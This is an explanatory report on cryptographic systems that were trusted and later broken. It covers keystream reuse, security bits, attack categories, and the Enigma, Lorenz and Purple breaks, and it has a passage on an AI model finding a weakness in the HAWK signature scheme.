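# Security systems that were widely trusted and later broken

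## What counts as breaking a security system?

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep messages secret, show who sent them and reveal whether anyone has altered them. For centuries it was used mostly by armies and embassies, but it now protects phone calls, bank cards, car keys, Wi-Fi networks and nearly every visit to a website. Outsiders have broken many systems that their owners trusted, including the Enigma machine, which Germany kept using in the Second World War while its enemies read the traffic, and hash functions and wireless protocols that standards bodies had approved. People call all of these "broken", but the word can mean that a mathematician has shown a cipher to be four times weaker than its designers claimed, which changes nothing for its users, or that a stranger with a laptop can read the messages.

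### Ciphers, keys and signatures

A cipher uses a secret key to turn readable text (plaintext) into unreadable text (ciphertext), and anyone who has the right key can turn it back. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An owner can replace a leaked key quickly, but a leaked design may be built into thousands of machines.

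Some ciphers work on fixed-size blocks of text. The best known is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001. It scrambles each block by repeating the same steps for 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the length of the key. A stream cipher instead stretches the key into a long run of random-looking bits, called the keystream. It combines the keystream with the message one bit at a time using XOR (exclusive or), which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. The receiver decrypts the message with the same operation, applying the same keystream a second time.

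This works only if the sender never uses one keystream for two messages, a rule that the cryptographer Matthew Green stresses in *Where Things Fall Apart* (2011). A small example shows why. Number the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, write each number in five bits, and suppose that a sender encrypts ATTACK and RETIRE with the same keystream, which begins 01101. The first letters come out like this:

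| | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | A = 00001 | R = 10010 |
| Keystream | 01101 | 01101 |
| Ciphertext | 01100 | 11111 |

An eavesdropper sees only the bottom row. The XOR of 01100 and 11111 is 10011, which is also the XOR of A and R. The keystream has cancelled out: (P1 ⊕ K) ⊕ (P2 ⊕ K) = P1 ⊕ P2, where P1 and P2 are the plaintexts, K is the keystream and ⊕ stands for XOR. The third letter is T in both messages, so the result there is 00000, and the eavesdropper learns that the letters match without guessing anything. If she then guesses that the first message reads ATTACK, one more XOR gives her RETIRE, and she knows she guessed right because it is a real word. Text that an attacker knows or guesses is called known plaintext; wartime codebreakers called it a crib. She never needed the key, and a stronger cipher would not have stopped her. The usual remedy is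 a nonce, a number meant to be used only once with a given key. The sender combines it with the key so that every message gets its own keystream. An initialization vector often serves as the nonce.

A hash function reduces any file to a short, fixed-length fingerprint and, in its basic form, uses no key. A user can use the fingerprint to check, for instance, that a downloaded program is the one its publisher released. Two different files with the same fingerprint are called a collision. Collisions must exist because there are more possible files than fingerprints, so security depends on nobody being able to find one.

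With an ordinary cipher, the sender and receiver must share a key before they can begin. A public-key scheme removes that need by giving each person two keys, one to publish and one to keep secret. Such schemes rely on a calculation that is easy to do but believed to be hard to reverse without a secret shortcut. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard, and RSA depends on that difference. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), Green points out that people have found only a handful of suitable calculations, and that too few researchers have studied even the older ones to rule out better attacks.

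Public-key schemes also make digital signatures possible. The signer uses the secret key to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. For speed, the signer normally signs the hash of a document rather than the document itself. An attacker who has a collision, meaning two files with the same hash, can therefore obtain a signature on a harmless file and attach it to a harmful one.

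### Bits of security

Cryptographers measure a system's strength by the work an attacker must do to break it. Under NIST's definitions of *security strength*, a system has S bits of security if breaking it takes roughly 2^S basic operations. If a cipher has no flaws, the attacker has to use brute force, which means trying every key. An n-bit key has 2^n possible values, called the key space, so each added bit doubles the search.

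The table gives the time for a full search at two speeds. The slower is a billion trials a second, which is more than a single processor core can manage. The faster is the Bitcoin network's hash rate, which *Too Much Crypto* (Aumasson, 2019) put at about 2^74 hashes every ten minutes, or some 3 × 10^19 a second. On average, a searcher finds the key halfway through.

| Trials | At a billion a second | At the Bitcoin network's rate |
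|---|---|---|
| 2^40 | 18 minutes | 35 billionths of a second |
| 2^56 | 2.3 years | 2 thousandths of a second |
| 2^80 | 38 million years | 11 hours |
| 2^128 | 10^22 years | 340 billion years |

Mining machines compute one particular hash and could not search for cipher keys, but they show how much computation people will pay for when they can profit from it. NIST no longer considers 80 bits sufficient, and its *Support a security strength* entry gives 112 bits as the minimum designers should aim for. Beyond 128 bits, further increases make little practical difference. Aumasson, a cryptographer who thinks his field uses excessive safety margins, quotes John Kelsey of NIST, who compared the difference between 80 and 128 bits to that between a mission to Mars and one to Alpha Centauri.

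Key length sets only an upper limit on security, because a mathematical shortcut can reduce the work of an attack without changing the key length. Even without a shortcut, a 256-bit hash offers only about 128 bits of security against collisions, because an attacker looking for one may match any file against any other. A recent shortcut affects HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. Post-quantum schemes are meant to withstand quantum computers, which could defeat most public-key systems now in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a previously unexploited symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, this reduced the expected work of recovering the key from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The scheme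 had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but the designers would have to double the size of the keys to restore the intended security.

### Where an attack can strike

Counting possible keys can also mislead because most attackers never try them. In *Security Pitfalls in Cryptography*, Schneier (1998) used a front-door lock as a comparison. A lock with four pins, each with ten positions, has 10,000 possible keys, and one with ten pins has 10 billion, but a house with the second lock is probably no safer, because burglars smash windows. Schneier's firm, Counterpane, analysed security products, and he reported that it could almost always find a way to bypass the algorithm.

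An attack on the algorithm targets its mathematics, as the one on HAWK did. An attack on the protocol instead exploits the rules for using the algorithm, such as who sends what, in which order and under which key. Schneier described key exchanges that did not guarantee that both parties would get the same key. His team had also shown that, given a secure protocol, they could build a second one that was secure by itself but broke the first when both ran on the same device with the same keys. He also warned of what is now called a downgrade attack, in which an attacker makes two parties fall back to an older, weaker option that both still support.

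The implementation is the software or hardware that carries out the protocol. One product that Schneier's firm examined kept the user's password in memory after the password window had closed, so the quality of its cipher did not matter. In the mid-1990s, researchers showed that they could recover RSA secret keys by timing a device's calculations. Before its work on HAWK, Anthropic used the same model to find programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other software relies on for encryption. The last part is the operator, the person who lends a colleague a password, keeps the weak factory settings or clicks past a certificate warning.

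These four categories overlap, and keystream reuse can fall into any of them except the first. The protocol may provide too few nonces, a programmer may let the counter reset to zero whenever the device restarts, or a clerk may send two messages on the same setting. All three give the eavesdropper the same advantage, but each needs a different repair.

It is harder to say how often each kind of attack succeeds. Schneier was generalising from the 1990s commercial products that his firm happened to examine. Aumasson reached a similar view two decades later, writing that attackers have almost never compromised an information system by breaking the mathematics of a modern cipher or hash function. He admits exceptions, including the hash function MD5, and excludes public-key schemes, where he acknowledges "spectacular failures".

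### Three dates

Three dates in the history of a broken system are easy to confuse. The first published weakness is the earliest public result showing that the system is less secure than claimed, even if no one can yet exploit it. The practical break comes when someone carries out an attack on the system as people use it, or could afford to. Withdrawal comes when the system leaves general use, which may be long after a standards body has declared it obsolete.

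Without these distinctions, AES could be called broken. Cryptographers have published a method that recovers a 128-bit AES key in about 2^126.2 steps instead of 2^128, if the attacker already has 2^88 matched pairs of plaintext and ciphertext. This counts as a first published weakness, and by a strict count it makes AES three to four times weaker than advertised. But nobody could run the attack, and Aumasson argues that it would take more resources in practice than trying every key. AES has no practical break, so it is reasonable to count it among the systems that have held.

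To reduce this confusion, Aumasson proposed four labels. A cipher is "analyzed" when the best attack reveals some internal structure but is no better than brute force. It is "attacked" when the attack beats brute force in theory but is physically impossible to carry out, such as one that takes 2^220 steps against a 256-bit key. It is "wounded" when the attack takes around 2^100 steps, because further improvement might make the attack practical, and "broken" at 2^80. In his view, only wounded and broken ciphers can call for action.

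An attack that takes few operations does not necessarily break a system in practice. *6 years after too much crypto* (Aumasson, 2025) describes an attack on the stream cipher ChaCha, cut down from 20 rounds to 6, that takes 2^57 operations, or minutes on a small cluster of graphics processors. But the attacker must first collect some two billion gigabytes of output and control the nonces. Cryptographers routinely attack cut-down ciphers to see how much margin the full version has. Along with the HAWK result, Anthropic published a faster attack on 7 of the 10 rounds of AES-128, and Green warned that readers would panic over the wrong one. The AES attack takes 2^89 operations, after the victim has encrypted 2^105 texts of the attacker's choosing. The HAWK attack came with code that ran in a few hours against a weakened version that HAWK's designers had set as a challenge. Green expects that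 HAWK will very likely never become a standard. If so, it will have been rejected over a published weakness without a practical break, because nobody had deployed it.

An official warning can also come before any public explanation of the weakness. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) urged the owners of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. In a joint statement with two other US offices, reported the same day in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agency added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". By 4 December the government had still not said which algorithms were affected (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). Meanwhile, some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller,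 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and its competitor OpenAI explained that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

These accounts are compatible. Somebody had found a weakness and the authorities were pressing for withdrawal, but the public had no result to examine and no practical break to point to. Withdrawal will take years, and the US federal deadline for completing the change is 2030, which an executive order had already brought forward from 2035 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The episode also shows a limit of the first date, that of publication, because an intelligence service or a company may have known of a flaw much earlier.

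### Why a list of failures is not a failure rate

The broken systems in this report were all deployed, or nearly standardised, by a government, company or standards body. The people responsible for them trusted them, and the public record is detailed enough to show when they failed. This selection favours famous disasters, and a list of failures alone can't show how often systems fail. Twenty broken ciphers would be a dreadful result out of 25 designs but a good one out of 2,000. Calculating a failure rate also requires counting the systems that held, so the report includes some of those.

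A design may be unbroken only because nobody competent has tried to break it, which makes it hard to count the designs that have survived. Aumasson calls having no published attacks the worst scenario for an algorithm, and too little analysis was one reason some candidates dropped out of recent competitions to choose new standards. Anthropic's researchers suspect that many ciphers now protecting real systems are in that position.

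## Why did Germany keep trusting Enigma while it was being read?

The German military tested its first army Enigma in 1927 and was still studying the machine's security in 1945. By then outsiders had been reading its messages, with interruptions, for twelve years. Polish mathematicians began in early 1933, and British codebreakers at Bletchley Park took over during the war, later with American help. Able Germans looked for weaknesses and found several, but their superiors kept the machine in service.

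### How the machine worked

Enigma looked like a portable typewriter with 26 lamps in place of paper. When the operator pressed a key, a lamp lit to show the letter that replaced it, and a radio operator sent the resulting text in Morse code. Inside the machine, each key press sent current along this path:

1. The current went first to the plugboard, where cables swapped letters in pairs. If a cable joined A to X, pressing A had the effect of pressing X. Letters without a cable passed through unchanged.
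2. A fixed ring of contacts, the entry drum, led the current to three rotors. Each rotor was a disc with 26 contacts on either face and irregular wiring between them, so it replaced one letter with another.
3. At the far end a fixed disc called the reflector, whose wires joined its contacts in pairs, sent the current back through the rotors by a different route.
4. The current crossed the plugboard again and lit a lamp.

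The right-hand rotor turned one step with every key press, so typing AAAA usually gave a mixture of letters. The middle rotor moved about once every 26 presses, and the left-hand one stayed still through most messages.

The reflector made the machine reciprocal. If A became U at some setting, U became A at the same setting, so the receiver could decrypt a message by typing it into a machine set up the same way. Ostwald (2023), in *Cryptographic design flaws of early Enigma*, traces the idea to Willi Korn, an engineer at the manufacturer, who patented it in 1926. Korn was wrong to expect that sending the current through each rotor twice would also improve security. Three rotors have 26³ = 17,576 positions with or without a reflector, and each position still gives just one substitution alphabet. The reflector also weakened the cipher by preventing any letter from enciphering to itself, since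 current could not return along the wire it had arrived on.

Operators worked with two keys. The daily key came from a printed monthly table and fixed the order of the rotors, the plugboard cables and the position of a movable ring on each rotor. The message key was a three-letter starting position for the rotors, which the operator chose afresh for each message so that the day's messages would not all run through the same series of alphabets. To tell the receiver the message key, the operator set the rotors to a starting position shared by the whole network, typed the key twice in case of bad reception, and put the six resulting letters at the head of the message.

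### How many keys?

By 1940 the army was choosing three rotors from a set of five and using ten plugboard cables. If we leave out the rings, which added little security, the number of keys is the product of three factors:

| Part of the key | Calculation | Possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Rotor order | 5 × 4 × 3 | 60 |
| Rotor positions | 26³ | 17,576 |
| Plugboard | 26! ÷ (6! × 10! × 2¹⁰) | 150,738,274,937,250 |

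The plugboard formula starts from the 26! ways of arranging the alphabet and treats the first 20 letters as ten pairs. It divides by 6! and 10! because the order of the six unplugged letters and the order of the ten cables don't matter, and by 2¹⁰ because each cable works in both directions. Multiplying the result by the other two factors gives about 1.6 × 10²⁰ keys, or 2⁶⁷. Even at a billion keys a second, a full search would take some 5,000 years.

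Nearly all of that number comes from the plugboard. Marian Rejewski, the mathematician who first broke the military machine, explains the German reasoning in *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma*. The original three rotors allowed only 6 × 17,576 = 105,456 combinations of order and position. German specialists thought this was too few, so they added the plugboard to ensure that an enemy who captured a machine still couldn't read anything without the key.

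But the plugboard did not turn, so it made the same swaps for every letter, all day. Ostwald compares it to the simplest kind of cipher, in which each letter always has the same substitute. Such a cipher has 26! keys (about 4 × 10²⁶), more than Enigma had, yet people solve it by hand. The plugboard did make Enigma harder to attack, though not 150 trillion times harder. British codebreakers who had broken an Italian model without a plugboard could not at first break the German version. The Polish and British methods both separated the plugboard from the rotors, searched for the rotor settings, and worked out the plugboard connections during that search or afterwards.

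### The doubled message key

Poland's Cipher Bureau hired Rejewski and two other young mathematicians, Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski, in September 1932. That autumn it gave Rejewski dozens of intercepted messages a day and a commercial Enigma, which had different wiring from the military model and no plugboard. He knew that each message opened with a three-letter key enciphered twice. The first and fourth letters therefore stood for the same unknown letter, enciphered three steps apart. The same was true of the second and fifth letters, and of the third and sixth.

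Rejewski illustrates his next step with a message that begins *dmq vbn*, which pairs *d* in first place with *v* in fourth. A second message has *v* in first place and *p* in fourth, and a third has *p* in first and *f* in fourth, which gives the chain d → v → p → f. With about 60 messages from one day, he could follow each chain until it returned to its starting letter. In his example, the 26 letters formed two loops of ten letters, two of two and two of one.

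The plugboard could change which letters stood in a loop, but it had no effect on the loop's length. If a cable swapped *d* with *k*, the two letters traded places and a loop of ten was still a loop of ten. The lengths depended on the rotors alone. The Poles later spent more than a year cataloguing them for all 105,456 combinations, after which they could find a day's rotor setting in 10 or 15 minutes. (The Germans changed the reflector in November 1937, just as the catalogue was ready, and the Poles had to start again.)

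But Rejewski first needed the wiring of the military rotors. He used the loops, and operators' habit of choosing keys such as *aaa*, to work out the alphabets that had enciphered the message keys. This gave him six equations describing the machine, with too many unknowns to solve. French intelligence then supplied the daily keys for September and October 1932, which it had bought from a German spy. Those keys gave him the plugboard settings.

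The equations still failed, because Rejewski had assumed that the entry drum was wired in keyboard order, as on the commercial machine. Around the end of the year he guessed alphabetical order instead, and this let him work out the wiring of the right-hand rotor. The two months of keys happened to fall in different quarters, with a different rotor on the right in each, so he could recover a second rotor's wiring in the same way. He considered the spy's documents "the decisive factor". He later thought of a method that didn't need them, but it was so laborious that he doubted the bureau would have had the patience for it.

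The army had put the standard plugboard model into service in June 1930, about two and a half years before the practical break. In a two-week test in early 1938, the Poles read 75% of the Enigma messages they intercepted. In December 1938 the Germans issued two more rotors, which raised the number of rotor orders from 6 to 60, and the Poles did not have the resources for ten times the work. In July 1939 they showed the British and French all their work on Enigma.

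### Guessed text and the bombe

The German army stopped enciphering each message key twice on 1 May 1940. From then on Bletchley Park relied mainly on cribs, or guessed plaintext. Good sources of cribs included weather reports, formal addresses, and messages that Bletchley had read on one network before they were repeated word for word on another.

A codebreaker who expected a particular phrase still had to find where it stood in the message, and here the reflector helped. Suppose the crib is WETTER, German for weather, and the ciphertext (invented for this example) reads RWIVTYRESX. No letter can stand above itself:

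| Crib starts at letter | Ciphertext | Crib | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R W I V T Y | W E T T E R | Possible |
| 2 | W I V T Y R | W E T T E R | Impossible: W, T and R coincide |
| 3 | I V T Y R E | W E T T E R | Impossible: T coincides |
| 4 | V T Y R E S | W E T T E R | Impossible: E coincides |
| 5 | T Y R E S X | W E T T E R | Possible |

If the ciphertext is otherwise random, each letter of a wrongly placed crib has a 25 in 26 chance of avoiding a clash. A wrong placement of a 20-letter crib therefore survives with probability (25/26)²⁰, or about 46%, so the codebreaker can rule out more than half of the wrong placements by eye before using any machinery. With a 50-letter crib, only 14% survive.

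The surviving placements went to the bombe, an electromechanical machine that Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman designed, which stepped through the rotor positions and looked for contradictions. In the first row of the table, the second key press turned E into W and the first turned W into R. At a given rotor setting, the bombe could test the assumption that a cable joined E to K. If the rotors at the second press turned K into P, then W had to be joined to P, and the rotors at the first press had to turn P into R's partner. In a longer crib, such chains often led back to E. If they gave E a partner other than K, the assumption was false. If every possible partner for E failed, the bombe rejected the rotor setting.

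A single contradiction ruled out an enormous number of plugboard arrangements at once. The bombes therefore had to try at most 60 × 17,576, or about a million, rotor settings for each crib, rather than all 1.6 × 10²⁰ keys.

Even so, the Allies never read everything. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* reports that in March 1944 Bletchley worked on more than 100,000 non-naval messages. It solved the keys for just over half, including 62% of air force traffic but only 30% of army traffic. When the U-boats adopted a four-rotor Enigma in February 1942, Bletchley could not read their main cipher again until December.

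### The Wicher case

The Germans received their first clear warning in autumn 1939. In captured Polish files they found decrypts of German messages, traces of an exceptionally secret section of the Cipher Bureau, and records of unusually large salaries for two mathematics students. Captured Poles said the bureau had broken Enigma, but they could not explain how. The Germans called the affair Wicher, after the Polish cover name. The fullest account is Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a formerly secret study for the NSA.

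The army had only just set up its first unit devoted to the security of its own communications. Three of its members, Carl Boehm, Hans Pietsch and Fritz Steinberg, had no experience of codebreaking, and two of them came from insurance companies. They soon noticed the weakness in the doubled message key that Rejewski had exploited in 1932, and their work led the army to drop the doubling. *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII* (Weierud and Zabell, 2019) treats the change as a result of the Wicher inquiry. *Case ‘Wicher’* (2014), a study based on the war diary of the army's cipher agency, finds no evidence of a connection and cites a German cryptanalyst, Otto Buggisch, who attributed the change to routine security work.

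The Germans had found the actual weakness but still did not believe that anyone had used it. Meyer reports that they thought an attack would have needed either a special machine or a lengthy operation on punched-card equipment. They doubted that the Poles had managed anything so large, but Rejewski and his colleagues had in fact built special machines.

Rivalry made the evidence harder to use. Germany had six main cipher organisations, which shared little information. The captured papers went to Captain Kempe of the army, who was on bad terms with Wilhelm Fenner, the chief cryptanalyst of the armed forces high command. Kempe told Fenner that the papers proved Enigma had been broken, but never let him see them. Fenner still assumed that the Poles had, at most, read a few messages that careless operators had sent on the same setting.

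The case came up again several times. The war diary records a meeting in April 1942 at which two naval officers asked the army for closer cooperation on Enigma, although Meyer thought the navy had never heard of the case. Interrogations of Polish prisoners that July produced little, partly because the police had arrested some of the wrong people. In September 1943 investigators questioned a Polish intelligence officer in the Neuengamme concentration camp. Around the same time, or early in 1944, two senior Polish officers held near Hamburg may have confirmed that Poland had read Enigma for years before the war. Buggisch said they talked freely, but another German officer said they refused.

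A full confession from the Polish prisoners might not have changed much. They knew nothing about cribs or bombes, and the Germans had altered both the machine and its procedures since 1939. Unable to tell which alteration had stopped the Poles, the investigators concluded that any break was in the past.

### The naval inquiries

Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, suspected in 1941 that the British were reading his messages. The high command suggested leaks or air reconnaissance instead and concluded that Enigma was not to blame, according to *Human factors and missed solutions to Enigma design weaknesses* (Thimbleby, 2016). In August 1943 the navy noticed that Allied forces had begun turning up at every U-boat rendezvous. That same month, German military intelligence passed on a report from an agent in the US Navy Department that the Americans were reading the U-boats' operational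 orders. The navy left the matter open and preferred to blame radar and treason. It eventually accepted that the Allies had probably read U-boat ciphers for a short time in 1943, but believed they had done so only by capturing or stealing the keys.

Ratcliff, in *Search for Security*, concludes from the surviving German investigations that their methods were flawed and that the investigators would not take obvious signs seriously. The criticism is fair, but the Allies also took trouble to mislead them. Allied commanders could act on a decrypt only if they had a second source as cover. Aircraft often "discovered" a submarine before anyone attacked it, so a U-boat captain who survived would truthfully report that a plane had spotted him. Radar was also a real danger to U-boats, so the Germans could plausibly blame it for losses that had another cause.

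### What the mathematicians found

German cryptologists knew a good deal about Enigma's weaknesses. In July 1944 the navy assigned Lieutenant Hans-Joachim Frowein, who knew nothing about the machine, to study its security with a small staff. Within six months he had found an attack on the naval Enigma that needed a crib of 25 letters, according to Weierud and Zabell, or 50, according to Meyer. The navy gave him a medal and ordered changes to the rotors, but they came too late to matter. Army analysts recorded in 1944 that they had found a general solution for certain cases of compromised keys, using "an extensive cryptanalytic auxiliary device", which sounds much like the machines Bletchley had been running since 1940.

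After the war, Buggisch listed Enigma's faults from memory for his interrogators. He said the fast rotor moved too regularly and the others too seldom, the machine needed more rotors and a larger set to choose from, and the reflector's wiring should have been changeable. The American assessors emphatically agreed, and thought that any one of these improvements could have prevented them from breaking Enigma.

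Gisbert Hasenjaeger, later a noted logician, reviewed the army Enigma before he had been to university and afterwards admitted that he had overlooked one of its major weaknesses. Walter Fricke, who designed cipher systems, told his interrogators that he and his colleagues had always wanted to attack the army's own messages as an enemy would, but the army never showed them any real traffic. They had only the procedures in the manual to analyse, so they couldn't detect operators' bad habits, such as choosing *aaa*.

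### Unbreakable, or not worth the enemy's trouble?

Historians disagree about what the Germans believed. Ratcliff describes a stubborn faith in Enigma that lasted beyond the war. As late as 1970, Heinz Bonatz, a former head of naval signals intelligence, insisted in print that the Allies could not have read it regularly. *Case ‘Wicher’* rejects the idea that the Germans thought the machine unbreakable, citing the many improvements they made to it. Weierud and Zabell emphasise a remark by the mathematician Wolfgang Franz, who led a codebreaking section in the armed forces' bureau. He wrote in 1946 that his colleagues recognised that many supposedly unbreakable systems could be solved "if serious efforts were made". On this reading, the Germans knew that Enigma was breakable in theory but could not imagine a government paying for the attack.

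The improvements are weaker evidence than they seem, because many of them guarded against traitors and captured key lists. Splitting traffic among more keys, for instance, limits the damage from a stolen list, even if the owner thinks the cipher is perfect. Franz's remark is better evidence. He was speaking of German systems in general, but the Allies had told him nothing of their successes, so his remark was not simply hindsight. Meyer also noticed that senior officials all told interrogators Enigma was unbreakable, while junior staff and the wartime records showed much less confidence. The senior officials had a motive to say this, since they used Enigma's supposed strength to excuse their own failure to break a similar British machine.

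The second reading therefore seems right for the mathematicians, and the first seems right for many of the people who could have acted on their advice. Both groups underestimated the scale of the Allied effort. An Allied prisoner in North Africa told the Germans about a very large joint "park" of punched-card equipment, and nobody followed up on the report. He was probably giving a garbled account of Bletchley Park.

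### Faults that nobody corrected

Some of the faults came from choices the designers made knowingly. In February 1928, officials from the defence ministry met the manufacturer to settle the plugboard's design. An earlier version had used single cables that could send A to X without also sending X to A. According to Ostwald, everyone present understood that the new version, which swapped letters in pairs, was weaker, but the officials chose it "for operational reasons" because the more complicated board invited mistakes. Welchman later wrote that returning to single cables, even during the war, would have greatly reduced and delayed his section's output.

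Thimbleby argues that the reflector's flaws were just as avoidable. A simple switch between enciphering and deciphering would have removed the need for a reciprocal machine, and Enigma's operators already used a rotary switch for the battery. He calculates that Enigma had fewer possible alphabets, by a factor of about 5 × 10¹³, because it was reciprocal and never left a letter unchanged. The objection to the plugboard figure applies here too, since this one also counts alphabets that nobody would have had to search. His explanation of why the faults lasted is more persuasive. People who believe a system is secure notice the evidence that agrees with them, and the work they have put into complicating it makes it harder to admit that the complications do not help. He also cautions against hindsight, because the designers had many choices to make and did not know which would prove critical.

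Fricke said that any proposal to change a system also met "a storm of protest" from the army, and that the staff officers who made the decisions usually knew nothing about cryptography. When the analysts warned in 1942 that all the army's hand ciphers were solvable, they were told that Germany had won all its battles so far using them.

Germany did introduce several good remedies, but late and piecemeal. The manufacturer had thought of a rewirable reflector in 1926, and the air force began using one in January 1944. *Enigma security measures* (2012), which draws on Bletchley's internal history, describes it as the hardest obstacle the codebreakers faced. They read only 13 days of traffic in the whole war from one army network that changed the reflector's wiring every day. But the air force often used the old and new reflectors with the same daily key, so breaking the messages sent with the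 old one gave Bletchley most of what it needed to break the rest.

A rotor with adjustable notches, which would have made the stepping irregular, was ready for production in February 1943. The authorities put off a decision because they still considered Enigma secure. They eventually ordered 12,000 of the rotors, which were nearing completion when the war ended.

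## Did other wartime cipher machines fail for the same reasons?

The German army used Enigma for most of its enciphered radio traffic, but its highest commands communicated by teleprinter, and some of their messages contained orders from Hitler. The SZ40, a cipher attachment made by the Lorenz company, enciphered these messages automatically. Bletchley Park, which called this traffic Tunny, eventually read it too.

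### Lorenz: one message sent twice

The Lorenz machine was a stream cipher for teleprinter messages, which represent each letter as five bits. Its twelve wheels produced a keystream of five-bit letters, which the machine combined with the message by XOR. Sending two messages on the same keystream would therefore expose both. Codebreakers called such a pair a depth.

Operators began each message with twelve letters that gave the wheels' starting positions. On 30 August 1941, the British intercepted two very long messages that both began HQIBPEXEZMUG, according to *Tunny Machine*, a declassified NSA article. *FISH and I*, a 1998 lecture by the mathematician William Tutte, explains that they were two attempts at the same text with different spacing and punctuation. These differences put the two versions out of step, so each word recovered from one helped with the other. Identical versions would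 have produced identical ciphertexts and revealed nothing. John Tiltman, a senior codebreaker, read both messages and recovered about 4,000 letters of keystream.

The British had never seen the machine, and for three months they could not explain the keystream. Then Tutte took the first bit of each letter and wrote them out in rows, looking for patterns that repeated in the same column. The twelve-letter groups suggested wheels with 23 or 25 positions, so he made each row 23 × 25 = 575 bits long. Few patterns repeated vertically, but many repeated one place to the left in the row below, so the true interval was 574. One factor of 574 is 41, and rows of 41 bits gave even better results.

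The first bit was the sum of two wheels. One had 41 positions and moved with every letter, while the other had 43 and sometimes stood still. Tutte's colleagues helped him find similar pairs for the other four bits, and two more wheels that controlled the pauses. Bletchley called the five regular wheels chi and the five irregular ones, which all moved or stood still together, psi.

Tutte thought the Germans would have got away with either of their two mistakes alone. One was repeating a long message, and the other was choosing patterns for the psi wheels with too many runs of the same bit.

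### The attack that Colossus ran

*Colossus*, an illustrated history, dates the first reading of current Tunny traffic to July 1942. At first the codebreakers relied on operators reusing settings and on clues in the twelve-letter groups. The Germans later replaced those letters with a number, which the operator presumably looked up in a book. In response, Tutte devised a statistical method that didn't need a repeated setting, as long as Bletchley already knew the current wheel patterns.

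Write Z for a ciphertext bit, P for a plaintext bit, and χ and ψ for the bits from the two kinds of wheel. Let Δ be 0 if a bit stays the same from one letter to the next and 1 if it changes. For the first two of the five bits:

ΔZ₁ ⊕ ΔZ₂ = (Δχ₁ ⊕ Δχ₂) ⊕ (Δψ₁ ⊕ Δψ₂) ⊕ (ΔP₁ ⊕ ΔP₂)

Whenever the psi wheels stood still, neither psi bit changed and the psi term was 0. Tutte calculated that it would be 0 about 70% of the time overall. He expected the plaintext term to be 0 about 60% of the time in German military messages. The two terms cancel when both are 0 or both are 1, which happens in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of cases. The chi term would therefore match the ciphertext about 54% of the time when the first two chi wheels were in the right position, and about 50% of the time when they were in a wrong one. These two wheels had only 41 × 31 = 1,271 positions to try.

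Such a small difference shows up only in long messages. In 1,000 letters, the right position would score about 540 matches, but about seven wrong positions would score as high by luck. In 5,000 letters, the right position would score about 2,700, which a wrong position would almost never reach. But testing every position against 5,000 letters takes more than six million comparisons, so Post Office engineers mechanised the counting, first with relays and then with the valves of Colossus, one of the earliest electronic computers. Once the machine had found the chi positions, people removed the psi layer by hand.

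### What the German assessors concluded

German analysts had criticised the machine before the war. Weierud and Zabell report that in 1937 Erich Hüttenhain, the first mathematician in the armed forces' cipher bureau, and his colleague Fritz Menzer found that they could solve a message from an early SZ40, in which all the wheels moved regularly, within two days. The designers responded to this finding by adding the pauses.

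The US Army Security Agency's *Notes on German High Level Cryptography and Cryptanalysis* (1946), based on interrogations and captured papers, says that Hüttenhain expected the machine to provide good security for about two years. He let the army keep using it for longer, evidently reassured by the narrow radio beams that made its traffic hard to intercept. He also expected an attacker to start with the irregular wheels, so the models of 1943 and 1944 made their motion more complicated. The British attack started with the regular wheels, which the new models did not change. Hüttenhain eventually called their regular movement "a cardinal weakness", and a model that would have removed it was still in development when the war ended.

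Criticism led to greater improvements in the T52, a rival teleprinter machine from Siemens. After German analysts showed that early versions were breakable, its designers produced two versions that the Americans did not know how to attack in 1946. But the Germans made little use of these versions on radio links. Bletchley had also chosen to concentrate on Lorenz, because it was already learning a good deal about the navy and air force from Enigma but little about the army.

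### Purple: a split alphabet

In early 1939 Japan's Foreign Ministry began using a new machine that American codebreakers named Purple. It used stepping switches from telephone exchanges instead of rotors. Each switch had 25 positions, and the wiring at one position was unrelated to the wiring at the next, so Purple lacked the regularities that analysts exploited in rotor machines.

In Purple, the Japanese foreign ministry's cipher machine, a plugboard first divided the alphabet into two groups. Six letters went through one switch, which gave them 25 alphabets, and the other twenty went through three switches in a row, which gave them 25³ = 15,625. A letter from the group of six always came out as one of the same six, and about one time in six it came out unchanged. *PURPLE Revealed* (Freeman, Sullivan and Weierud) traces the split to an earlier machine, Red, which at first replaced vowels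 with vowels and consonants with consonants because telegraph companies charged double for text that nobody could pronounce. The ministry soon let any six letters form the small group, which removed the commercial reason for the split, but Purple kept it "for no cryptographic reason" (Christensen, 2022).

The machine mixed the letters within each group so thoroughly that they all appeared about equally often in the ciphertext. When the group of six consisted of common letters or rare ones, six letters stood out in the ciphertext as common or rare, so William Friedman's team at the US Army's Signal Intelligence Service could usually identify the group. Japanese clerks also began messages with a serial number, which provided known plaintext. The team soon recovered the 25 alphabets used for the six, which let it read scattered letters of every message.

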